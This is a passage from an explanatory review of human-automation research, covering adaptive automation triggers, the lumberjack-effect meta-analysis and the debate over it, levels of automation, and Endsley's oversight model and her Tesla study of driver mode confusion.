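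The benefit appeared after the automation resumed, when these people had the same work as the control group, so it did not come from a lighter workload. This supports Endsley's view that involvement matters, but the ten minutes may also have taught people what a failure looked like, and a short training session might have done the same. The group with a fixed schedule improved too, so the benefit did not depend on measuring each person's performance.

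A critical event can also trigger a shift in control. In an aircraft's air defence system, for example, the start of a particular attack sequence could activate all the defences. Designers can fit such triggers to known tactics or emergencies, but only ones they have thought of. The triggers also work the same way however well the operator is coping. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, operators can choose to have a system run normal plant operations automatically. The system reverts to manual when it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor. That puts people in charge of a situation the automation may not be able to handle, but it also gives them more to do at a very busy time.

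A third trigger is a drop in the operator's performance. It allows for differences between people, since someone who is coping well gets no unnecessary help. But control shifts only after performance has fallen, and the computer must be able to score that performance. If the computer can detect that the operator has missed something, it could often just point it out.

A model of the operator can predict overload before performance drops. Suppose controllers usually start to miss conflicts when they have more than 15 aircraft. The system could then offer help at 15, though this would be too early for some and too late for others. Hilburn and colleagues (1997) tested something similar with a tool that advised controllers on descent paths. Physiological measures indicated lower workload when the tool was available only in heavy traffic than when it was available all the time. Comparing adaptive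 automation with constant automation is a fairer test than comparing it with no automation, which several other studies did.

### Measuring engagement from brain waves

The last kind of trigger is a physiological signal, such as heart rate or eye movements. It can work even when an operator is only watching and the computer has no performance to score. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) used an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They compared several indices and found that this one reflected engagement in a task best:

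engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Beta waves are relatively fast and tend to increase with alert mental activity. Alpha and theta waves are slower and more common in relaxed or drowsy people. Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2004), in *An evaluation of an adaptive automation system using a cognitive vigilance task*, multiplied the ratio by 20. With a beta power of 6, an alpha power of 8 and a theta power of 4, the index would be 20 × 6/(8 + 4), or 10. If the person became drowsy and the values changed to 4, 10 and 6, the index would fall to 5.

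The system returns the task to manual control when the index falls, and automates it when the index rises. This is negative feedback, because each change should push the index back towards the middle. Under positive feedback, the system would automate more as the person became less engaged, which should reduce their engagement further. Pope and colleagues used this difference to choose between indices, since a good index should make the system stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback.

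That test is clever because it doesn't rely on people's opinions of how engaged they were. But it doesn't show that they were engaged with the right thing. The crew at Cali would probably have had a high index while they were reprogramming their computer.

A system with a single threshold may also switch too often. In the invented example below, the task starts automatic and the system reads the index every ten seconds. With one threshold, the task is automatic when the index is above 10 and manual when it is below 10. With two thresholds, the task becomes manual only when the index falls below 8, and automatic again only when it rises above 12.

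| Time (seconds) | Index | One threshold (10) | Two thresholds (8 and 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 20 | 9.7 | Manual | Automatic |
| 30 | 10.3 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 40 | 9.6 | Manual | Automatic |
| 50 | 10.2 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 60 | 8.9 | Manual | Automatic |
| 70 | 7.8 | Manual | Manual |
| 80 | 9.4 | Manual | Manual |
| 90 | 10.6 | Automatic | Manual |
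| 100 | 12.3 | Automatic | Automatic |

The system with one threshold switches six times in 100 seconds, mostly because of small fluctuations. The system with two thresholds switches only twice, because readings between 8 and 12 don't trigger a switch. Thermostats use the same method to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds. However, the system with two thresholds responds more slowly, and an operator whose index settled at 8.5 could stay under automation indefinitely.

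Another solution, which Taylor and colleagues suggested in 2013, is to switch only after a change has lasted. If the single-threshold system needed three readings in a row on the other side of 10, it would switch just once, at 80 seconds.

O'Hara and Higgins describe an EEG experiment from 2003. Students in one group received help with a tracking task when their EEG indicated a rise in workload. A second group received help on the same schedule, whatever their own EEG showed, and a third received it at random times. The first group tracked better and reported less workload than the other two. Since the second group received as much help as the first, the benefit must have come from matching the help to each student's EEG. The researchers measured only performance and workload, so the experiment does not show whether anyone became more aware.

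Adaptive allocation may also improve performance only when workload is very low or very high, as Prinzel found in earlier work described in *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques* (Prinzel, Pope and Freeman, 2001).

### Effects on awareness and on workload

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied both the level of automation and the timing of control. Students eliminated moving targets, as in the 1999 experiment, while doing a separate monitoring task. Control of the target task alternated on a fixed schedule between manual operation and a low, intermediate or high level of automation. Kaber and Endsley compared these arrangements with fully manual and fully automatic control.

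Awareness and how well students dealt with the targets depended mainly on the level of automation. Students performed best at low levels and were most aware at intermediate levels. The proportion of time under automation mainly affected workload and performance on the monitoring task.

This weakens the claim that adaptive automation keeps operators aware, because changing the timing mostly affected how busy people were. If a level of automation leaves operators with a poor understanding, adding manual periods probably won't fix it. But the schedule wasn't based on what the students needed, so better timing might have had more effect on awareness. In the 1996 experiment, manual periods did help people notice failures, which is a different part of awareness from understanding a set of targets.

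The experiment in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) used a performance trigger. Sixteen people each carried out 12 five-minute missions with a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. They identified targets from the drone, told the ground vehicle what to do when it stopped, answered radio calls, and pressed a key whenever they saw an icon move on a map.

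In a third of the missions they had no automation. In another third, called static automation, software took over the identification of targets halfway through. In the adaptive missions, it took over at the same point, but only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the four icon movements so far. The results for the second half, along with workload ratings for the whole mission, were as follows:

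| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | about 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 43 | 33 | 24 |

Both kinds of automation helped. Adaptive automation did significantly better than static automation on icon movements and workload, but not on the awareness questions. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that two questions in each half of a mission may have been too few to detect a difference.

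The questions may have partly measured how much time people had to answer, as well as their awareness. Guessing on yes-or-no questions should give a score of about 50 percent, but people without automation scored 30 percent, probably because they were too busy to answer many of the questions.

The comparison between adaptive and static automation has a more serious problem. People performed so poorly in the first half that the software took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, giving them the same help at the same point as in the static missions. The trigger changed only the other four missions, in which people got less help. It is hard to see how this could have improved detection by 15 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that automating target identification helps a busy operator, but weak evidence that a performance trigger helps.

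Calhoun, Ward and Ruff (2011) also compared adaptive with static automation, for people supervising several drones. With adaptive automation, people analysed images better and rated their own awareness higher. In a follow-up the next year, performance was again better with adaptive automation, but the difference in self-rated awareness was not statistically significant. Self-ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

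The benefit also depends on which part of the work the computer takes over. In an air traffic control simulation by Kaber and colleagues (2005), adaptive automation was more effective for gathering information and carrying out actions than for analysing information and making decisions. This fits Endsley's advice to automate routine actions first.

### The conflict with having few modes

Adaptive automation serves the principle of keeping people involved, but each level it can switch to is in effect another mode. The operator has to know which level is active and who is responsible for what. O'Hara and Higgins warn that too many configurations could cause the same confusion as the modes of a flight management system. The level can also change without a command from the operator, and pilots are poor at noticing such changes.

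Adaptive automation that shifts control to relieve overload does so when the operator has the least attention to spare for the change. In a study of people supervising an unmanned ground vehicle, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that the switching itself harmed performance when workload was high. They thought the changes distracted people who were already very busy. Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007) studied people playing the video game Tetris with automation that showed where a block would land. Switching disrupted performance whether the automation was being turned on or off. Those switches followed a schedule, so better timing might have made them less disruptive.

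In the more successful experiments, the system announced its changes clearly. Parasuraman and colleagues used a spoken and a written message in their 2009 study, and the pilots in the one-hour flight saw warnings before and after each change. The results therefore do not show that silent changes would be safe. Announcements also interrupt people, but they are much less disruptive when a system changes level twice an hour than when it changes every ten seconds. Using two thresholds makes changes less frequent, so it also makes the principle of visible status easier to follow.

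The conflict remains in a recent proposal for naval officers supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk et al., 2026) proposes a different level of automation for each part of the work. The system would gather and interpret information largely by itself, then propose ranked actions for the officer to choose from. It would carry out routine manoeuvres automatically but need approval for safety-critical ones. The paper lists mode confusion among the disadvantages, because officers may misunderstand who is in control.

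They would reduce this risk by letting officers set the rules before a mission and by always requiring human approval for critical tasks. Who may act would then depend mainly on the kind of action, which an officer can learn, rather than on a reading of the officer's mental state. But one version of "human-approved" execution also lets the system act when a visible countdown ends, so an officer busy elsewhere could approve something by failing to notice it. Two naval experts assessed the mixed design and two others assessed earlier versions, so its effect on awareness is still unknown.

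### Letting the operator choose

In adaptable automation, the operator changes the level of automation, so changes don't come as a surprise and the operator can prepare for them. Choosing the level also keeps the operator involved in one more decision. The National Academies cite a 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun, which found that adaptable automation generally led to better performance and workload than adaptive automation, and that people preferred it. Calhoun noted that there were few studies to draw on.

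Findings on workload differ between studies. Kidwell and colleagues (2012) had students supervise several autonomous vehicles. The students performed better and were more confident when they chose the level of automation than when their performance triggered the changes, but their workload was higher.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, found a result less favourable to adaptable automation. In one experiment, people's EEG signals switched a tracking task between manual and automatic. In the other, people switched it themselves. Those with the EEG system reported less workload and were more aware of the readings on their gauges, but other differences between the two experiments may have contributed.

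Choosing whether to turn on automation is extra work, and a busy operator may not think it worthwhile. Suppose it takes 12 seconds to open a menu and turn on a tool that saves two seconds per target. This saves time only if more than six targets remain, and the operator can't deal with any of them during those 12 seconds. Overloaded operators may therefore carry on without help they would have welcomed earlier. A single button would be quicker, but operators would still have to notice that they needed help.

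Some systems combine the two approaches. Li and colleagues (2013) tested this with students moving a simulated robot arm. The level of automation changed when the student chose to change it or when performance dropped, and the student could override the automatic changes. This generally led to better performance and lower workload than the alternatives, and students liked it best. They preferred changing the level themselves to having it changed automatically, partly because unexpected changes sometimes confused them. A combined system seems the best choice for most work, since operators can plan ahead when they have time and still get help when they don't.

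### Automatic recovery in a fighter

The F-16's ground collision system, which the National Academies classify as adaptive automation, takes control without asking when the pilot may be unconscious or disoriented. It has saved several lives. An adaptable version, which would wait for the pilot's request, would be useless, because a pilot who knew enough to request a recovery could pull up instead. The system is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that the operator should always decide.

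It avoids many of the usual problems because it intervenes late and briefly. Pilots don't need to track several levels, and a pilot who is flying low on purpose can usually continue without interference. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) suggested that people accept a machine taking over to do something they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. In a driving simulator, Itoh and Inagaki (2014) found that a system that overrode the driver's steering prevented collisions most effectively, but drivers found it less acceptable than weaker forms of help.

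The National Academies warn that the fighter system may increase complacency. Pilots who expect it to save them might pay less attention to the terrain, which would cancel some of the safety benefit. The system also doesn't restore the pilot's awareness. When it returns control, the aircraft is flying level, but the pilot may be as disoriented as before.

The aircraft's path towards the ground triggers the system, so it does not need to assess the pilot's mental state. Whether the pilot has fainted or is looking at the wrong instrument, the aircraft has to climb. Helping a controller with 20 aircraft is much harder, because a high workload reading would not identify which aircraft the controller had lost track of. Taking over the wrong ones could leave the controller knowing even less about the traffic.

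## The lumberjack effect and the dispute over it, 2014 to 2024

By 2014, researchers had compared different amounts of automation for more than twenty years, and their results still conflicted. Endsley and Kiris found that people understood less when a computer made the decisions, while Endsley and Kaber found that they understood more. Most of the experiments were too small to settle the matter alone, so Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 of them in a meta-analysis.

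They were testing what Wickens, an American psychologist, calls the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. The more of the work the system does, the faster and more accurate the surgeons should be while it functions, and the worse they should do when it fails.

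### How the meta-analysis worked

The 18 experiments covered tasks as different as flying and process control. To compare them, the researchers ranked the versions within each experiment by degree of automation. Manual work ranked zero. A version ranked higher if it did more within the same stage, extended to a later stage, or both. For example, a medical system that diagnoses a patient and recommends a treatment ranks above one that only diagnoses.

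These rules can't rank every pair of systems. A system that imposes a single diagnosis and stops there has a higher level of automation than one that suggests several diagnoses and several treatments, but the second system reaches a later stage. None of the 18 experiments compared such a pair.

The researchers then ranked the results. Versions that differed significantly got different ranks, and the others tied. Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1, measured how closely the results followed the degree of automation. It looks at every pair of versions and counts the pairs in which both rankings have the same order (C) and the pairs in which they have opposite orders (D):

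tau = (C − D) / √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on results)

Suppose an experiment compares three versions, and people do best with the most automated one and worse, but equally well, with the other two. In two of the three pairs, people do better with the more automated version, and the third pair is tied, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

The researchers used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. But ranking treats a large difference in a small experiment as a tie if it was not statistically significant, and it can give a trivial difference in a large experiment a perfect score of 1. The averages therefore show how consistently the results point in one direction, but give little indication of how large the gains or losses are.

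| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit of automation in routine work is well supported, but the evidence of harm is thinner. Of the nine experiments that made people take over after a breakdown, five found that they did worse after more automation. Of the eleven experiments on awareness, five found that more automation reduced it, four found no effect, and two, both by Endsley and Kaber, found that it improved.

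The tests were also one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would have doubled the p values to about 0.06 for failure performance and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. One-tailed tests are defensible because the researchers had a clear prediction, but the results were less conclusive than they often appear in later summaries.

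The awareness figure has another weakness. Besides using direct tests such as SAGAT, the researchers counted certain errors as signs of lost awareness, such as following wrong advice without noticing it was wrong. An experiment scored this way can't show that lost awareness caused the error.

### Where the harm grows

Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or interpreted information with automation that also helped choose an action. In these six, the average correlation with routine performance was +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, far worse than the −0.34 for all the experiments. Onnasch and her co-authors concluded that operators become much more vulnerable when automation takes over some or all of the choice. They linked this to the generation effect, the finding that people better remember things they produced themselves.

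However, only two of those six experiments appear to have contributed to the −0.90, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. Sarter and Schroeder's study of icing gives the idea some independent support, since inaccurate commands harmed pilots' performance more than inaccurate status displays did. The boundary is plausible and useful, but two experiments from one group can't show that it holds in every kind of work.

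The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without risk, so "medium is best" is poor advice. "Medium" could describe a system that interprets all the data and leaves the choice to the operator, or one that chooses and waits for consent. If the boundary between these is real, the second is considerably riskier when the operator may have to take over. That supports Endsley's principle of helping operators understand the situation instead of supplying decisions. Even so, as the National Academies judged in 2022, intermediate levels generally don't improve awareness enough to solve the problem.

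More automation can still be worthwhile despite the lumberjack effect. In a hypothetical example, a system that recommends actions prevents five more errors per 1,000 cases than one that only displays the evidence, but when it fails, operators make errors 50 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. Each failure causes 0.3 extra errors on average, so the recommendations are worth having unless they fail in more than about 17 of the 1,000 cases. If an error during a failure does ten times as much harm as a routine one, the limit falls below two.

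### Nuclear operators and a stuck valve

Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, thought designers of complex systems should not rely on these results. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students, and one of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. By the meta-analysis's own scoring, none of the four showed that more automation harmed awareness or performance after a failure. They argued that complex systems differ in kind from laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours, so the laboratory results may not carry over.

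That scoring, though, leaves out the harm that inaccurate advice did in Sarter and Schroeder's study, which tested airline pilots in a realistic simulator. The meta-analysis included only the study's benefit to routine performance, probably because its failure category covered complete breakdowns and not bad advice. The trade-off therefore did appear in at least one experiment with experts.

Jamieson and Skraaning's main evidence was their own experiment, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. They tested the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor, using a computerized procedure system. The experiment compared four degrees of automation, starting with manual work.

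During the test, one relief valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not continue because its next step required the valve to be closed. A second fault elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief valves into use again. The crew had to close a separate block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant. Each crew completed four versions of the scenario, each with a different relief valve and a different second fault.

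More automation did not make the crews slower or worse at handling the stuck valve, and it did not change their workload. Their awareness scores rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying predictions from simple work to complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning also had results from other realistic simulators. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed an experiment in France in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without measurably worsening awareness, workload or performance during failures. But most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Researchers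 searched the records for operators who had fallen out of the loop and identified 17 probable cases. After experts reviewed these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

These experiments are a serious challenge because they tested licensed operators in realistic simulators, who are much closer to the people Endsley's principles are for. Such operators might also not show the effect because, as Hawley and colleagues said, expertise can partly replace continuous involvement.

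### The replies

Wickens and colleagues answered in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test. Their most basic objection was that a valve had failed, while the procedure system had kept working and had not given wrong advice. They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether any loss in crew performance during a failure came with a gain in normal work.

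The measure of awareness was the easiest part of the study to criticize. At the end of each scenario, operators rated how important eight measurements, such as pressures or temperatures, had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. In her 2024 reply, Endsley added that nobody had validated the questionnaire, and that operators might have worked out by the end of a scenario what had confused them earlier.

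Skraaning and Jamieson replied that no measure of awareness was sufficiently validated for process control, and that Wickens's group had accepted much looser evidence in its meta-analysis. Both points are fair, but ratings of importance still don't measure what the crews knew when the valve stuck, so the claim that automation improved awareness is weak. The finding that automation did not harm performance doesn't depend on the questionnaire.

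Both replies argued that the researchers could have missed a real difference because eight crews gave them only eight measurements of performance at each degree of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson had already addressed this by adding data from two more scenarios. They put the power of the larger analysis at 0.94, meaning a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. Endsley did not discuss this reanalysis in her reply. The size of the sample no longer explains the lack of a significant effect, although the larger analysis could still have missed an effect smaller than the one they assumed.

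Endsley also thought that the crews would hardly have been surprised by a stuck valve after the first scenario. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews had not simply learned the solution, since some never thought of closing the block valve and others did so late. But a crew can fail to find a solution and still expect trouble. Endsley's objection also applies to much of the evidence for the lumberjack effect, including Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, in which failures were frequent.

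Her objection that the crews had no competing tasks is less convincing. She described the work as stepping through a checklist, which gives people little reason to look away. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, the crews were monitoring a whole plant and dealing with several problems at once. But the automation stopped at the stuck valve, which probably alerted even an inattentive crew. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about automation that keeps working on wrong information, as the autopilot did on the Royal Majesty.

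The operators' opinions supported the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning reported that operators rated out-of-the-loop problems as worse when the procedures were more automated. Wickens and colleagues thought this deserved more weight, but Skraaning and Jamieson suggested that the operators might simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Either could be right, and the ratings can't show whether the crews would have performed worse in a harder scenario.

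Endsley's last argument was that experienced operators do lose track of automation in real work. She classified the 26 aviation accidents and incidents in Gawron's review and found that 58 percent involved poor awareness or being out of the loop. These cases show that experts are not immune. But they can't show that the risk rises with the degree of automation, because Gawron had selected them for automation's part in them and there was no comparison with flights that used less automation.

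Endsley also argued that the lumberjack effect concerns probabilities, so a few studies that fail to find it do not disprove it. That is true, but designers also need to know how large the effect is and in which kinds of work it occurs. Wickens and colleagues more cautiously called its application to complex work an open question, which seems the fairest reading of the evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning showed that designers cannot assume the trade-off in every complex system, but they studied only one kind of procedure automation in one plant, which is too little evidence to justify ignoring the trade-off.

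### What counts as an automation failure

Unlike Wickens, Endsley agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning that the stuck valve was a relevant test, because many real automation failures start outside the automation.

Skraaning and Jamieson developed this idea in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They thought experimenters relied too much on one kind of failure, in which the automation suddenly stops for no apparent reason. Their classification also included systemic failures, such as a faulty sensor feeding wrong data to automation that otherwise works as designed, and breakdowns in how people and automation interact, such as hidden modes. Under a narrow definition, the Royal Majesty's autopilot would not count as having failed, because it followed its programming throughout.

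Endsley agreed that researchers should define failure more carefully, but she thought the classification mixed causes with effects and put too much blame on operators. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they wanted a list of realistic failures for experimenters to use, not a theory of accidents. They also said their original diagram had attributed most operator errors to things like poor training and excessive workload.

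The wider definition matters for the lumberjack effect because different failures may harm operators in different ways. An operator knows to take over when automation stops, but has to notice the problem first when it continues with wrong data, and more automation may make that harder. An experiment that tests only stoppages could miss much of the danger.

### Later experiments on nuclear procedures

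In 2021, Qing Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures for nuclear emergencies. With more automation, operators performed better and had a lower mental workload, but their awareness declined. This fits the lumberjack effect better than Jamieson and Skraaning's results do. However, the procedures differed in form as well as in the amount of automation, so either could have affected awareness.

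In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) had novice students use two versions of an automated emergency procedure. The first acted only with the student's consent, while the second acted unless the student intervened. Students reported more time pressure with the second version (28 out of 100, compared with 19) but responded faster on a separate task (about 10 seconds, compared with 12.5).

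More automation seemed to free some of the students' attention, even though it made the work feel more hurried. The experiment can't settle the dispute because it measured workload and trust, not how well students coped when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning also did not want to apply results from participants like these to licensed crews.

### Are levels the wrong unit of design?

Some critics object to levels of automation even as a way of describing the problem. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues complained that many approaches to human-machine cooperation, including adaptive automation, divide up tasks by level. They wanted designers to start from interdependence, or what people and machines need from each other while they work.

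In the example of the detour around a thunderstorm, Decision Support means that the pilot picks from the computer's routes. The label doesn't specify whether the pilot can see why the computer left out a third route, or can change one leg without starting again. A designer who considered interdependence would have to answer both questions, and either answer could affect the pilot's awareness as much as who makes the final choice.

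Levels of automation can also be hard to assign in real work. Jamieson and Skraaning described an attempt to calculate the level in six realistic nuclear scenarios from records of what the automatic devices and the operators did. The researchers could justify almost any classification, depending on which devices they included and whether they counted the actions or timed them.

According to Jamieson and Skraaning, several airlines started with rigid policies that ranked cockpit automation from low to high, but dropped the rankings after finding that pilots combined the autopilot, autothrottle and other features in ways that did not form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

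Sheridan, who had devised the scale with Verplank, also later explained that he never intended levels as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020).

Kaber acknowledged many of the criticisms. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that his 2018 paper included the complaint that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. But he thought levels of automation were useful and that researchers should keep them until they had something better. He wanted more detailed levels that would describe how people respond to each one. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would fix a faulty concept, and thought that waiting for a replacement discouraged people from looking for one.

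In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) suggested that designers could use levels of automation early in a project to identify possible ways of dividing the work and predict their effects. They could then use Johnson's method to work out how people and machines would coordinate, and refine the design by testing prototypes.

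This is a reasonable compromise. The airlines' experience is good evidence against rating a whole cockpit on one scale, and a level of automation is too vague to serve as a specification. But researchers needed some way to describe how much automation does before they could ask whether harm grows when it starts choosing actions. Levels remain useful for such comparisons, provided that designers don't mistake them for a complete description of the work.

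Endsley took a similar position in 2018, according to Kaber. She thought levels of automation were still useful but that designers needed a model covering more factors. In her own model, the level of automation was one of several variables.

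## The 2017 restatement and its test in a Tesla

Endsley published the Human-Autonomy System Oversight model in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of several decades of research on how people oversee automation. The model connects a designer's choices to the operator's chances of noticing a problem and taking over in time.

### How the oversight model works

In the model, good oversight depends on awareness of both the task and the automation. A driver whose car steers itself needs to know that a truck is braking ahead and whether the car has detected it. This awareness depends on where operators direct their attention, how engaged they are and what the interface shows them.

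Operators check a system less once they trust it. Endsley lists several influences on trust besides reliability, including how recently the system failed, how well operators understand it and how confident they are in their own ability to do the task. Ideally, trust would change with the situation, so that a driver would rely on the car on a clear highway but watch it closely near roadworks.

The interface affects awareness more directly, and it also affects workload. A driver who has to search menus to find out what the car is doing has less time to look at the road.

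The remaining choices, which mainly affect engagement and workload, are the level of automation, whether that level changes during the task, and the granularity of control, meaning how detailed the operator's instructions must be. The U.S. Air Force report describes four grades of granularity. In a car, the finest would be steering by hand. At the next grade, the driver would program each step, such as a speed and a lane. With playbook control, the driver would call up a prepared manoeuvre, such as overtaking. With goal-based control, the driver would only enter a destination.

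Entering a destination takes little work, but it creates a long queue of tasks, which Endsley advises against. The Air Force report therefore recommends that designers take extra measures to keep operators informed when instructions are coarse.

The same design choice can therefore help awareness by reducing workload and harm it by reducing engagement. The model gives the direction of each influence but not its size, so designers can't use it to predict which will be stronger. This also makes the model hard to refute, since either result would fit. It is probably most useful to designers as a reminder of what to measure when they test a system.

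### The automation conundrum

Endsley's automation conundrum is that a system's overseers become less likely to know what they need to know, and less able to take over, as automation is added and as it becomes more reliable and robust. This goes further than the lumberjack effect, which concerns how much a machine does, because it also covers how reliable the machine is. According to the conundrum, a software update that only removed errors would make the overseer worse at catching those that remained.

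Researchers could test the conundrum by giving several groups the same automation with different error rates. After some months, every group would face the same unannounced failure. If the group with the most reliable version noticed the failure and recovered as well as the others, the conundrum would not hold for that kind of work.

Accidents could fall even if it is true, because better automation also leaves people fewer errors to catch. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1 percent of them, or one per 100,000 miles. After an update, the car makes an error only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has stopped paying close attention and misses 20 percent. That is one missed error per 50,000 miles, which makes the car twice as dangerous as before. If the update had cut errors to one every 50,000 miles, the same inattentive driver would miss one per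 250,000 miles, and the car would be safer than it was originally.

At worst, the driver misses every error, so in this example any improvement of more than a hundredfold would make the car safer even if the driver slept. Endsley's further claim, that the conundrum will "undermine performance and safety in many applications", is therefore most plausible for automation that is good enough for its overseer to stop paying attention but still makes errors fairly often. The claim appears in *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's announcement of the paper. Endsley limited the claim to systems that need human oversight to perform successfully.

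### What changed in the guidelines

The announcement lists seven of the 2017 guidelines. Most of them develop principles from the handbook of 2003 and 2012:

| 2017 guideline | Earlier principle | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Automate only where necessary, to keep people engaged | Automate only if necessary | Little |
| Be consistent | Keep automation consistent between modes | Little |
| Integrate information to improve awareness | Support awareness instead of supplying decisions | Names the kind of support |
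| Fit users' goals and mental models, with little mental effort | Organize displays around the operator's goals | Applies advice on displays to automation |
| Make transitions to human control highly obvious | Make modes and system states salient | Adds the handover |
| Be transparent, so that people can understand and predict the system | Make modes and system states salient | Adds reasons and future actions |
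| Avoid complexity | Avoid creating many modes | Covers the whole system |

Transparency had already become a separate guideline in the 2015 Air Force report, which recommended that designers show the automation's goals and assumptions, its current and projected actions, and how much confidence its data and algorithms deserve. The report also recommended improving the interface before automating a task to reduce workload, because a better display might be enough.

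The 2015 report softened the advice against cues that direct attention, allowing them if they are highly reliable. But Yeh, Wickens and Seagull's experiment with accurate cues showed that reliability does not remove the whole problem.

Support for transitions is the most useful addition for cars. Endsley included both switching the automation on and unexpected returns to manual control. When switching it on, a driver needs to know whether the system can handle the road. Before an unexpected return to manual control, the driver needs to know that control is coming back, why, and how soon. A label that changes from "on" to "off" shows the mode but provides none of this information.

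### Six months in a Model S

Endsley tried out these ideas by driving a Tesla Model S for six months. She assessed her situation awareness and recorded her experiences with the car's automated features, including problems. She was the only driver, and she published the results in 2017 as a preliminary study.

Endsley reported mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, gaps in driver training, difficulty forming a mental model of the car, and susceptibility to distraction. Interactions between modes can be hard to predict even when each mode is simple. Suppose one feature controls speed and another controls steering, and turning the wheel switches off only the steering feature. A driver who turns the wheel to take over may expect the car to slow on a bend, but the speed control keeps it at 65 miles per hour.

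Her awareness also became more variable, which is a more complicated result than a steady decline. The variability makes sense if automation frees attention that drivers can give to the road or to something else. A driver might notice a merging truck earlier than usual on one stretch and miss a road sign on the next.

Endsley also found that automation replaced continuous control with a series of separate commands. The driver switches a feature on, sets a speed, asks for a lane change and switches the feature off, instead of constantly making small steering corrections. Each command is another chance to make a mode error. The driver's decisions also become more complex, because the driver has to judge the car as well as the traffic. Endsley's 2018 slides list some of these judgements: whether the system is working, is getting good data, is within the conditions its programmers planned for,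 and will achieve what the person wants.

She then evaluated the car against her design principles. The problems she had recorded relate most directly to the principles about modes, consistency and visible status. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* reports that Endsley attributed the mode confusion to a lack of salient audio warnings. If she is right, adding such warnings could be a fairly cheap fix.

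One driver is enough to show that a problem can happen. If someone who has studied mode errors for decades can lose track of a car's mode, ordinary drivers probably can too. The study also lasted six months, much longer than most experiments, so it could capture habits that take weeks to form.

One driver's experience can't show how common the problems are or whether they cause crashes. Endsley may have noticed more mode confusion than other drivers because she was looking for it, and keeping a record may have made her more attentive than an ordinary owner. Her ratings of her own awareness could not account for hazards she never noticed. Because she wrote the principles, drove the car and judged it herself, the evaluation is better seen as a demonstration of how to apply the principles than as a test of whether they are right.

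Other researchers have since seen some of the same problems. *Group trust dynamics* describes an experiment in which people drove a Model X in groups. Eight of the groups (44 percent) discussed problems with the design of the automation, and one driver, asked to turn Autopilot back on, had thought it was already on. Novakazi and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite error, in which drivers believe that automation is off when it is active, and note that many studies have observed mode confusion in cars with several levels of automation. Endsley's confusion was therefore probably not peculiar to her or to one car.

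### What larger studies of drivers found

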